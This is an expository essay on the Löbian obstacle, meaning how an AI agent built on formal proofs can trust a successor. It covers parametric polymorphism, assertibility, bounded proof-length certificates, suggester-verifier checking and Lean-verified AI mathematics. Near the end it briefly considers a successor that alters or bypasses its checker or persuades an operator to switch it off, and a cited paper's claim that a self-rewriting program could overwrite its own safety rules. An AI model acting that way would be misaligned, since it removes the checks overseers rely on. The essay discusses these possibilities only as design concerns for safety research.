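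Łełyk and Walsh cite Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh's sharper result that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a computer can check the last part for any given x and y. All sound theories are 2-consistent, but so are some unsound ones.

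To prove this, suppose that such a sequence exists. "Every theory in the sequence proves the next one 2-consistent" is then a true statement of the right form, because it says that for every theory there is a proof. So the first theory remains consistent if we add this statement. The enlarged theory proves that the second theory is 2-consistent and that the sequence continues from there, so it proves that a sequence of this kind exists. The assumption that there is such a sequence is therefore consistent. A theory that includes this assumption can repeat the argument and prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so there is no such sequence.

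An infinite sequence of sound theories is still possible if each theory has to establish the next one's reliability only for a limited class of statements. In Fallenstein's sequence, Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and a parent using Tₙ can trust a successor using Tₙ₊₁ about any statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". If such a statement were false, some number would fail the check, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove that it fails, which would refute the statement. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and proves the statement, the statement is true.

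This is enough for a goal like "the world is never destroyed", as long as a computer could check in principle whether the world is intact at any given time. It does not cover "the agent eventually presses the button", because no check at a particular time can show that this is false. Fallenstein and Soares extend the approach to agents whose payoffs count for less the later they come, so the agent cares when it presses the button. If the weights on all future payoffs have a known finite total, the remaining payoffs eventually become too small to change which of two actions is better. A finite calculation can therefore expose a false claim that one action is at least as good as another.

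Agents that do not use proofs can procrastinate too. An early system based on probabilities has the same problem, and so do agents that use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the oracle's answers can be consistent with each other even if they imply both that some agent will eventually press the button and that no particular agent will.

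### One theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every agent. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some ordinary number, but no axiom says which. Call the theory Tκ. For every statement φ(κ), it has the axiom:

*If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).*

The theory in the axiom is Tκ itself. In "the world stays safe for κ steps", for example, Tκ can trust its own proof for κ−1 steps. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, by induction:

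1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their "if" part is false. The rest of Tκ is PA, so all its theorems are true.
2. Suppose all theorems of Tκ are true when κ is n. Now let κ be n+1. The new axioms then say that if Tκ proves φ(κ), φ(n) is true. By our assumption, it is. So the axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.

This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When φ is a contradiction, the axiom implies that Tκ is consistent if κ > 0. But Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0, because all its axioms are true when κ is 0, so it does not prove its own consistency.

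Suppose an agent may act at time t only if Tκ proves that its act keeps the world safe through time t+κ. The successor follows the same rule at time t+1, so it needs a proof of safety through time t+1+κ, and the parent knows this from the successor's program. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the parent replace κ with κ−1 and conclude that the world stays safe through time t+κ, as its own rule requires. If κ = 0, the parent only has to prove safety through time t, which is before the successor acts. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way, so no agent needs a weaker theory.

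An outsider can conclude more from the parent's proof than the parent can. The theorem is true for every value of κ, so an outsider who has followed the induction knows that the world stays safe forever. The parent can conclude only that the world stays safe for κ steps, because it cannot carry out the induction, which would prove its own theory consistent.

The construction works because κ has no fixed value. If κ were 1,000, an agent could approve a plan that is harmless for 1,000 steps and disastrous afterwards. Since the agent instead needs a proof that works for every value of κ, it has to reject that plan. It also has to press the button in the procrastination paradox, because κ might be 0, in which case it cannot rely on its later self's proof.

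So Tκ avoids both the false theorem and the shrinking theories, but an agent using it does not know what its own proofs show. That seems a much smaller drawback than believing that ZF is inconsistent, at least when the goal is to keep something safe. Fallenstein later helped implement a version of the idea in a proof assistant.

### Weaver's impossibility proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim another advantage for the descending theories, which they call reflectively coherent quantified belief. A theory T has this property if, whenever it proves "for every n, T proves φ(n)", it also proves "for every n, φ(n)". PA does not have it, as Goodstein's theorem shows. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proves that no consistent theory has it if the theory contains PA and a machine can list its axioms:

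1. Let φ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T".
2. T proves "for every n, T proves φ(n)", by the same easy argument that PA can give about its own proofs in Artemov's case.
3. If T had the property, it would therefore prove "for every n, φ(n)", which says that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T would be inconsistent.

Weaver is right, because Herreshoff's theories contain PA, have axioms that a machine can list, and are consistent if ZF is, so the proof applies to them. They do have a similar property. If T₀ proves "for every n, T₁ proves φ(n)", then T₀ also proves "for every n, φ(n)", because it has proved T₁ sound. This does not work with T₀ in place of T₁, so an agent in T₀ can draw general conclusions from what its successor can prove, but not always from what it can prove itself. Fallenstein's Tκ cannot have the original property either.

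### Assertible statements

The result matters for an agent that may act only once it has proved "for every n, φ(n)", because it might know that it could prove each case and still not be allowed to act. Weaver considers deleting "it is provable that" from the agent's theorems, but this can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two mentions of provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

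Weaver instead adds a new predicate, Assert, to a theory such as PA. Assert(φ) is meant to express that φ has a perfect rational justification. The main axioms are:

- φ → Assert(φ).
- Assert(φ → ψ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(ψ)).
- Assert("for every n, φ(n)") holds exactly when Assert(φ(n)) holds for every n.

A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. No axiom allows φ to be inferred from Assert(φ). Weaver also does not assume that statements containing Assert are either true or false, because that assumption, together with the other axioms, would make a contradiction assertible.

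The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and if φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ. The system can therefore work through any proof and show that each line is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It proves that, for every n, it can prove that n does not code a contradiction. So each of these statements is assertible, and by the third axiom, so is the statement that no number codes a contradiction. But the system cannot infer from this that it is consistent.

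Weaver lets the agent act anyway with a "box rule", under which Assert(φ) permits any action that φ would permit. If its assistant reports a proof of φ, the agent knows that φ is assertible and can act without checking the proof. It then behaves as if it had concluded that φ is true, without having to draw that conclusion.

This is useful only to the extent that assertible statements are true. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, his system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. But if the original theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The axioms for Assert would still hold if every statement were assertible, so the system can never prove that a statement is not assertible. Someone who doubts the original theory therefore learns nothing from the system's proof that its consistency is assertible.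 The assurance that assertible arithmetical statements are true comes from Weaver's proof, which assumes that the original theory is sound.

To let an agent approve successors that act on their own, Weaver needs constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one larger than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its act makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"). The second agent's rule is the same but uses κ₂. The first agent can show that anything the second proves is assertible. This adds one more "assertible" to the κ₂ in the second agent's proof, giving κ₂+1, which equals κ₁. The first agent can therefore approve the second, and each later agent can approve its successor in the same way.

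Any finite number of these constants can be ordinary numbers, but all of them together cannot, because ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and thinks something nonstandard of this kind is probably unavoidable. He also assumes without proof that his result about false statements carries over to the system with the new constants. His original proof does not cover this system because it requires a base theory that is true of the ordinary numbers. He mentions a simpler alternative, which is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act.

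### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Weaver's predicate satisfies the counterparts of all three of Löb's conditions, P1 to P3. Adding the step from "assertible" to "true" would let the system prove everything, so he has to do without it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead gives up the counterpart of P3 in its logics of knowledge and belief. For knowledge, this is the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper keeps the counterparts of P1 and P2, along with the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent does not believe contradictions.

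The paper proposes two such logics. In the stronger one, an agent may believe φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. The weaker one requires only that its knowledge not rule this out. Both conditions are sensible for a cautious reasoner. The paper rejects a rule requiring the agent to believe that it knows φ, because P3 for belief would then follow. Without P3, the usual proof of Löb's theorem doesn't work.

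But giving up P3 does not make the logic of knowledge consistent if agents can use self-referential sentences, as the paper insists they can. The reason is a paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and then the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it. That is what the sentence says, so the logic has proved the sentence. By the counterpart of P1, the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it does know the sentence, which is a contradiction. The proof uses only self-reference, the counterpart of P1 and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

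This particular argument does not apply to the logic of belief, because a belief can be false. But that logic would not help a parent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA. The parent cannot give up P3, because P3 is a provable fact about proofs in PA.

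## Certifying a successor for a limited number of steps

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Weaver wanted their agents to trust proofs of any length. A real successor has limited memory and time, so it can only act on proofs up to some length. If the parent knows this limit, it needs only a small part of the soundness schema, and T can prove that part about itself.

### Trust in proofs up to a fixed length

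□[k]φ means "φ has a T-proof of at most k symbols". For any particular number k and sentence φ, T proves □[k]φ → φ, by the same two cases as in explicit reflection. Either φ has such a proof, so T proves φ, or T can refute □[k]φ by checking that no string of up to k symbols proves φ.

The parent only needs to know how long the successor's proof can be, whereas explicit reflection required the proof itself. In the register example, the parent could not prove that the successor would never write 3 and 5. It can prove this if the successor's checker rejects every proof longer than a million symbols. T refutes "3 times 5 is 12" in a few lines, so a proof of that claim within the limit would give a contradiction at most slightly longer than a million symbols. T can prove that no contradiction that short exists.

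The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required, as with programs that verify neural networks. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. The number of binary strings of up to a million symbols has over 301,000 digits. The parent therefore needs a proof in T that is much shorter than one that checks every candidate.

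### How long the certificate must be

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. In 1979 Harvey Friedman found a lower bound on the length of T's shortest proof of Con(n). *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) gives a short version of the argument, which follows Gödel's but keeps track of proof lengths. The argument assumes that if T proves a statement in m symbols, it can prove in h(m) symbols that it has done so. Let f be the inverse of h, so that h(f(n)) = n.

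1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence A equivalent to "A has no T-proof of f(n) symbols or fewer".
2. Suppose A had such a proof. T could then prove, in about n symbols, that this proof exists. But T would also have proved A, which implies that it does not exist. So T would contradict itself within about n symbols. If Con(n) is true, A therefore has no such proof.
3. T can carry out step 2 itself, in so few symbols that they hardly count. So T has a very short proof of "if Con(n), then A".
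4. If T could prove Con(n) in f(n) symbols, it could prove A in about f(n) symbols, which step 2 rules out.

The certificate therefore needs more than about f(n) symbols. In 1979 Friedman took h(m) to be m² and applied it twice, getting a lower bound of about n^(1/4). The newer version applies h once and gives n^(1/2). Friedman now thinks h(m) is much closer to m, probably m times something like a logarithm, which would bring the bound close to n.

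*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) states the general result for any consistent theory T that contains S¹₂, a weak theory of arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can recognise in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). For every such T there is some ε > 0 such that the shortest T-proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. Pudlák improved this bound to the order of n/(log n)² for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule, which allows naming an object after proving that one exists.

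Pudlák also found proofs far shorter than the exhaustive one. The usual consistency proof requires a definition of truth for all of T's sentences, which T cannot give. But T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only such sentences. Pudlák used these partial definitions to show that T has proofs of Con(n) with length polynomial in n, provided that T has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its objects. With the C-rule, the length is at most a fixed multiple of n.

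PA and ZF have infinitely many axioms, but Pudlák proved a polynomial bound for them too. The parent doesn't have to search for these proofs. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that writes them out in polynomial time.

### A successor limited to a million symbols

Suppose n is one million and T has finitely many axioms and the C-rule. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so n/(log n)² is about 2,500. The certificate has at least some constant times 2,500 symbols, and at most some other constant times a million. Pudlák's general statement of the bounds does not give the constants, and Friedman calls the position on hard numbers for realistic systems "rather unclear".

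A computer can check a proof in time roughly proportional to its length, if each step is marked with the earlier lines it uses. So a certificate of C million symbols takes about as long to check as C of the successor's longest proofs, which have a million symbols each. If C is 100 and the successor will deliver only one proof, the parent should wait and check that proof. If the successor will deliver a million proofs of full length, checking the certificate takes far less time than checking them all. The certificate also lets the parent approve the successor in advance, which may matter more than the time saved if the parent will not be there to check the proofs.

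Checking each proof gives the parent more than Con(n) does, because it establishes φ whatever φ is. Con(n) protects only against false statements that T can refute within the limit. For other statements, the parent needs □[k]φ → φ. If T can prove φ, a proof of this conditional need only be slightly longer than the proof of φ. If T cannot, a proof of the conditional is in effect a certificate for another theory, T plus "not φ", because a short T-proof of φ would make that theory inconsistent. So a lower bound on proof length like Pudlák's also applies here, in exactly the cases where the parent cannot prove φ.

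The lower bound also limits how long a successor's proofs can be if the parent is to certify it. In an online discussion, Timothy Chow asked about the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000 symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied by citing Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)². For Chow's number this is about 2^980 symbols, far more than any computer could store. If a successor uses proofs of a trillion symbols, the same formula gives about 630 million, so a parent with room for a million could probably not certify it in their shared theory. Yet the ability to handle longer proofs may well be the reason for building the successor.

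In a line of successors, each agent's certificate for the next must fit within its own limit on proof length. If a certificate for proofs of up to n symbols takes 10n symbols, an agent limited to a million symbols can certify a successor limited to 100,000, which can certify one limited to 10,000. The limit shrinks even though all three agents use the same theory. The known bounds do not settle whether it has to shrink, because they leave open that a certificate for n symbols could be shorter than n symbols.

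### Parents with a stronger or weaker theory

Certificates are very short for a parent whose theory proves T consistent, as T+1 does. The parent proves the general statement once and then substitutes a particular n. When n is one million, the substitution adds little more than the number itself, which has 20 binary digits.

If the parent's theory is weaker than the successor's, the proofs probably have to be much longer. Pudlák reports the conjecture that if T proves a theory S consistent, no polynomial in n bounds the length of S-proofs that T has no contradiction of length n or less. Proving the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem, so a proof is unlikely soon. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what such a conjecture would mean for someone who accepts only a weak system and asks whether PA is safe to use. Any certificate that person accepted would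 rule out only contradictions much shorter than the certificate.

However, a parent may be able to certify, for a limited number of steps, some successors that prove more than it does, using certificates whose length grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Pudlák includes an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš that a theory S with finitely many axioms can have polynomial certificates for S plus a true statement that S cannot prove. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* gives a more natural example, in which PA has such certificates for PA plus a weakened statement of its own consistency.

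### One proof for every length

A parent cannot cover every n with a single proof in T of "for every n, Con(n)", because that statement says that T is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof. Friedman's bound also rules it out. If T had such a proof, it could prove each Con(n) by substituting n, which takes only about log n symbols. For large n, that is fewer than the n^ε symbols the bound requires.

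T can even prove that, for every n, the certificate-writing program produces a correct T-proof of Con(n). As with Artemov's selector proofs, this does not let T prove that Con(n) holds for every n.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that the obstacle also returns when the statement and the limit on proof length both vary with k. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on the length of its proofs. Then:

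*If T proves ∀k (□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)), then for some number m, T proves ∀k > m, p(k).*

Suppose T has a single proof that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then T can already prove p(k) for all k beyond some point, provided f(k) grows fast enough. It must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k), for any constant c, where E is Critch's function, much like Friedman's h. A condition like this is natural because a proof of p(k) normally has to mention k, which takes about log k symbols. Critch expects E to be roughly linear in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) = (log k)² grows fast enough. When k is a million, that limit allows proofs of only about 400 symbols.

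The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem and also keeps track of proof lengths. Critch chooses a limit g(k) well below f(k) and a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. From a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols, T can assemble a proof of p(k) with fewer than f(k) symbols, once k is large enough.
2. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So T has proved "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is equivalent to ψ(k).
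3. This is one proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so ψ(k) has a proof of fewer than g(k) symbols.
4. By step 2, p(k) follows.

Step 3 works because T has a single proof for all k. The argument doesn't apply to separate certificates, because they can get longer as k grows. So let p(k) be the statement that the successor's act in round k is safe. To have one general proof that it may trust the successor's short proofs, the parent must already be able to prove safety for all but finitely many rounds.

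Critch uses the theorem to show that programs can cooperate. Each of two copies of a program called FairBot reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. The copies cooperate whenever k is large enough, though it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and refuse. Critch says that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got this wrong or gave an invalid argument. To see why the theorem applies, let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The program's code guarantees that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols, and T can prove this for all k at once. T can prove the conditional because FairBot's own action makes it true, whereas a parent checking whether a successor's act is safe has no such guarantee.

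### Approximate trust over a bounded horizon

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a limited number of steps differently. They describe a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified successor. The limit ensures that the simulation always ends, so the program always gets a score. To deal with the Löbian obstacle, they give up exact self-verification and require only "approximate successor trust" over the same number of steps.

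They do not define approximate trust or prove that it is enough, and their main theorems are about other questions. One states that a chain of rewrites can turn the program into any other program, but its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. They conclude that the program could overwrite any safety rule in its own code, so people would have to enforce such rules from outside. Another theorem states that no algorithm can decide in general whether a successor meets a given performance target.

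Zhang and colleagues come closest to a guarantee with a version of the program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. They conclude that every such rewrite is optimal if the program's axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still prove a false claim about how well a successor will do, so the argument needs the axioms to be sound, at least about claims of this kind.

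A simulation also has to run for a specific number of steps, so it shows nothing about what the successor will do after that, unlike Fallenstein's "safe for κ steps". If trust in each successor is only approximate, someone would also have to show that the errors stay small over many rewrites. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that small errors in a language model's description of its own weights would compound from one rewrite to the next.

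## Checking each proof instead of trusting the successor's reasoning

A certificate that covers all of a successor's short proofs saves the parent from checking them one at a time, so a parent willing to check each proof doesn't need the certificate. Such a parent can let the successor reason in any way, as long as every action requires a proof that a fixed checker accepts. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the parent has a specific proof each time.

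### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent in which a "suggester" proposes acts and a simple verifier checks proofs in a theory T such as ZFC. The suggester may be very intelligent, but nobody fully trusts it. The agent also has a fallback policy, which specifies a default act for every observation.

1. The agent makes an observation and looks up the default act.
2. The suggester proposes another act, with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. (Expected utility is the average payoff, weighted by how likely each outcome is.)
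3. If the verifier accepts the proof, the agent performs the proposed act.
4. If the proof is invalid, or the suggester has none, the agent performs the default act.

The agent needs only a definition of expected utility for the proofs to refer to, and never has to calculate its value. If the default is to do nothing, the fallback policy is unlikely to cause a disaster, and the suggester is meant to find something better.

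The verifier can be far weaker than the suggester. In the register example, finding two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 might be hard, but checking 2 and 6 takes one addition and one multiplication. The suggester can use guesswork, a theory stronger than T, or even an inconsistent theory, because the verifier checks only the finished proof, which must be in T.

The accepted acts are good only if T's theorems are true, and Fallenstein and Soares assume they are when they argue that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. But the parent already relies on T whenever it acts on its own proofs, so accepting a checked proof from the successor adds no new assumption.

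The Löbian obstacle returns if the proposed act is to replace the whole agent, including the verifier, with another of the same design. To prove that the new agent will do at least as well as its default act, the parent would need the soundness of T. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this soundness for all acts only if it already proved that every possible act is at least as good as the default, which would make the new fallback policy the worst policy possible.

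A designer can avoid this by keeping the verifier fixed and changing only the suggester. The verifier checks each act the same way whatever the suggester is, so nobody has to prove anything about a new suggester.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists were already using the same division of labour for ordinary software in the 1990s. An operating system sometimes has to run a stranger's code inside its kernel, the core program that controls the machine, where a bad instruction can do great damage. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, makes the stranger responsible for showing that the code is safe:

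1. The host publishes a safety policy. It gives the conditions under which each operation is allowed, what the program may assume when it starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The producer writes the program and adds a statement to each loop that must be true every time the loop repeats.
3. A simple procedure turns the program and these statements into one logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
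4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
5. The host works out the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof really proves it.
6. The host then runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Because of the fifth step, the host does not need to know who wrote the code. If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe.

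Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Checking the proofs took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the host had to do it only once. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent filters run by a standard interpreter that checks memory accesses as they happen. Finding the proofs was harder, and Necula doubted that his method would work for programs of realistic size. He also pointed out that a producer can change the program to make it easier to prove safe, for example by adding a check before it reads from an array. A successor could similarly choose a plan it can prove safe over a slightly better one that it can't.

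Necula's host approves a whole program in advance, which a parent reasoning in PA often cannot do for its successor. The host can do this because a packet filter does not act on proofs, so the host does not need to establish that the filter's conclusions are true. If the program were itself a checker that used the host's own theory to admit other programs, the host would face the Löbian obstacle too.

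### AI-written mathematics in Lean

In 2026 mathematicians began to depend on this arrangement for proofs that no person could read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said that it had "full confidence" in the proof and that its checker had accepted the code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that independent mathematicians had used several different Lean checkers.

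None of this required anyone to trust Claude's reasoning, or even to understand it. Lean's checker has a small core, the kernel, which tests each step against fixed rules and has no mathematical insight at all. (Whether the kernel itself is correct is a separate question, for which the several independent versions offer some protection.)

The prover doesn't have to be right very often either. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, cites Google DeepMind's grading of 200 candidate AI-written solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". A prover with that record would be useless if people had to take its word, but with a reliable checker, its wrong proofs waste only the time it takes to reject them.

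### What the statement leaves out

A checker confirms that a proof of a particular formal statement is valid, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement expresses what people wanted to know.

This caused trouble with another 2026 result. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the checker has verified only the Lean proof, and a person still has to check the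 written one.

The question itself can also be unclear. In January 2026 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's statement on the website that collects Erdős problems was vague at the time, and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Lean could not determine which reading was the right one. *LeanMarathon* says that a complete Lean proof closes the gap revealed by DeepMind's count, but it does so only for invalid arguments, because Lean would also accept a valid proof that answers a trivial reading of the question.

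A program's specification can require surprisingly little. Necula gives the example of a routine that adds up the integers in a list. His policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A routine that always returned 0 would pass, and so would one that never finished. This policy is right for a host that only wants to protect its memory, but would be a poor one for somebody who needed the sum.

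This problem is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because its definition of expected utility has to describe both what its makers value and how the world works. If the definition is wrong, the verifier will still accept a valid proof that an action maximises it. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, though they expect it to be more useful for reasoning about source code.

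### The assistant whose word is not enough

Checking every proof can also feel like wasted effort. Weaver imagines a machine that is allowed to perform an act once it has proved a statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and raises an alert when it has proved A. When the alert comes, the machine knows that a proof of A exists, because it knows that the assistant works correctly. But it is still not allowed to act until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

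This adds little work for proofs of moderate length, because checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. Weaver also considers a simple way to avoid the extra work, which is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable. If the theory is sound, A then has a proof, so the new rule permits only what a long enough proof would already have permitted. The machine could also accept proofs that it is provable that A is provable, and so on for any number of layers.

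The number of layers matters. Suppose the assistant also follows the relaxed rule and reports A after establishing it at some layer. The machine can add one to the layer number and act, but only if the assistant reports that number instead of just saying "A is established".

A parable from online discussions of the problem shows why this caution makes sense. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor accepts it, and she has checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor accepted it from an earlier advisor for the same reason, and the chain goes back through an infinite past. Everybody has checked the reliability of the person before them, but nobody has proved the theorem. They could have come to believe 0 = 1 in the same way. Reporting the number of layers prevents this, because the number falls with each step back, so the chain must eventually reach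 someone who has the actual proof.

The machine can get stuck even with this rule. Weaver notes that it might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half alone ought to permit the act, but the rule does not cover the combined statement.

### Proofs that are too long or too late

Sometimes the proof is too long for the machine to check. Weaver points out that the machine may have a short proof that a statement A is provable, and even a program that would write out the proof of A, when the proof of A is astronomically long.

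Gödel's speed-up theorem (1936) shows how extreme this can get when the successor uses a stronger theory than the checker. Let S be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, PA has a theorem with an S-proof of some length n but no PA-proof of length f(n) or less. For these two theories the argument is short:

1. Suppose some f were a counterexample, so that every PA theorem with an S-proof of length n had a PA-proof of length at most f(n).
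2. For any statement φ, S has an easy proof of "PA is consistent or φ", because the first half is an axiom. A computer can work out the length n of this proof.
3. The computer could then find out whether PA also proves "PA is consistent or φ", by trying every possible proof up to length f(n).
4. PA proves that statement exactly when the theory "PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent" proves φ. So the computer could decide, for every φ, whether this theory proves it.
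5. No computer can do that for a consistent theory that contains PA, and this theory is consistent if PA is. So there is no such f.

A successor that reasons in S might therefore prove in a page that an act is safe, while the shortest proof its parent's PA checker would accept is too long to fit in any computer. The theorem does not show that useful acts depend on statements like this, and most engineering probably doesn't. If a useful act did, the parent's makers could add the missing axiom to the checker. This would barely lengthen the program, but they would have to believe the axiom.

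In current practice, excess length has more ordinary causes. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Of these proofs, 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. The OpenAI proofs were longer mostly because they relied more on automated proof-finding tools. Padding doesn't stop a checker from accepting a proof, but it makes the proof slower to read.

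Time limits are probably a more serious problem for an agent than Gödel's theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it. If the suggester has no proof by the time the agent must act, the agent takes its default act. Doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when a car is about to hit a wall and needs to brake. Necula's method avoids the delay by doing the difficult work in advance, but the agent's makers then have to prove something about every situation the program might meet.

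### A successor that can reach the checker

All these guarantees assume that programs cannot bypass or alter the checker. Necula calls his system tamper-proof in the sense that nobody can gain anything by altering the code or the proof. A program that could alter the host's checker could defeat the guarantees without changing the code or the proof.

A safety policy can forbid programs from writing to the checker's memory, and the proof then has to cover this rule too. Such rules only cover the kinds of tampering that the policy's designers anticipated. A successor that persuaded an operator to switch the checker off would not break any rule about memory. Even its correct answers to an operator's questions can influence what happens next, so a designer would have to decide whether sending a message counts as an action that requires a proof.

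There are also legitimate reasons to change a checker, such as making it faster. If the parent can prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs, it can show that the two behave alike without assuming that T is sound. But under Fallenstein and Soares's rule, the parent would still have to prove that the agent's future acts will be good enough, and the obstacle would return.

### A certificate with an "if"

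Some readers of this research suggest that a conditional proof might be enough for all practical purposes. The parent cannot prove that its successor is reliable, but it can often prove that if its own reasoning is reliable, so is its successor's.

The conditional proof may well be enough for a person who already trusts T. It shows that the successor's program follows T's rules and acts only on T's theorems, which excludes many bugs. A parent that has to decide by itself also needs a rule for what it may do with the conditional, and the obvious rules fail.

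If an AI system may perform an act whenever the theory T proves "if T is sound, this act is safe", it is in effect reasoning in T+1, which is T plus the assumption that T is sound. Each successor must therefore again be weaker than its parent.

The parent might instead assume that its own rule is reliable. The rule would then permit an act b whenever T proves "if every act this rule permits is safe, then b is safe". But this rule permits every act, including unsafe ones. Adding the assumption "every act this rule permits is safe" to T as an axiom gives an enlarged theory that proves b safe exactly when the rule permits b. The new axiom therefore implies that if the enlarged theory proves b safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves that b is safe, so T proves the conditional that the rule requires, for any b.

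### Acting on proofs without proving them sound

A bolder reply is that there is no obstacle, because an agent that reasons in T can act on T's theorems without proving T sound. Similarly, a chess program plays by the rules in its code, though nothing in the code states that these are the real rules of chess. On this view, the agent's trust in T lies outside T, in how the agent applies theorems to the world. That trust should extend to a proof in T from any other source, so a parent can leave the proving to a faster successor and use the results.

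This is correct about proofs that the parent receives, and it explains why the suggester-verifier design works. But the obstacle concerns proofs the successor has not found yet, which the parent must trust in advance if the successor is to act alone.

Critics of the reply therefore ask what the agent would do differently. If its trust in T changes which acts it approves, somebody can write down the new rule. If that rule just lets the agent treat T's theorems as true, the result is T+1 again. If the trust changes nothing, the agent is the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described and still can't approve its successor.

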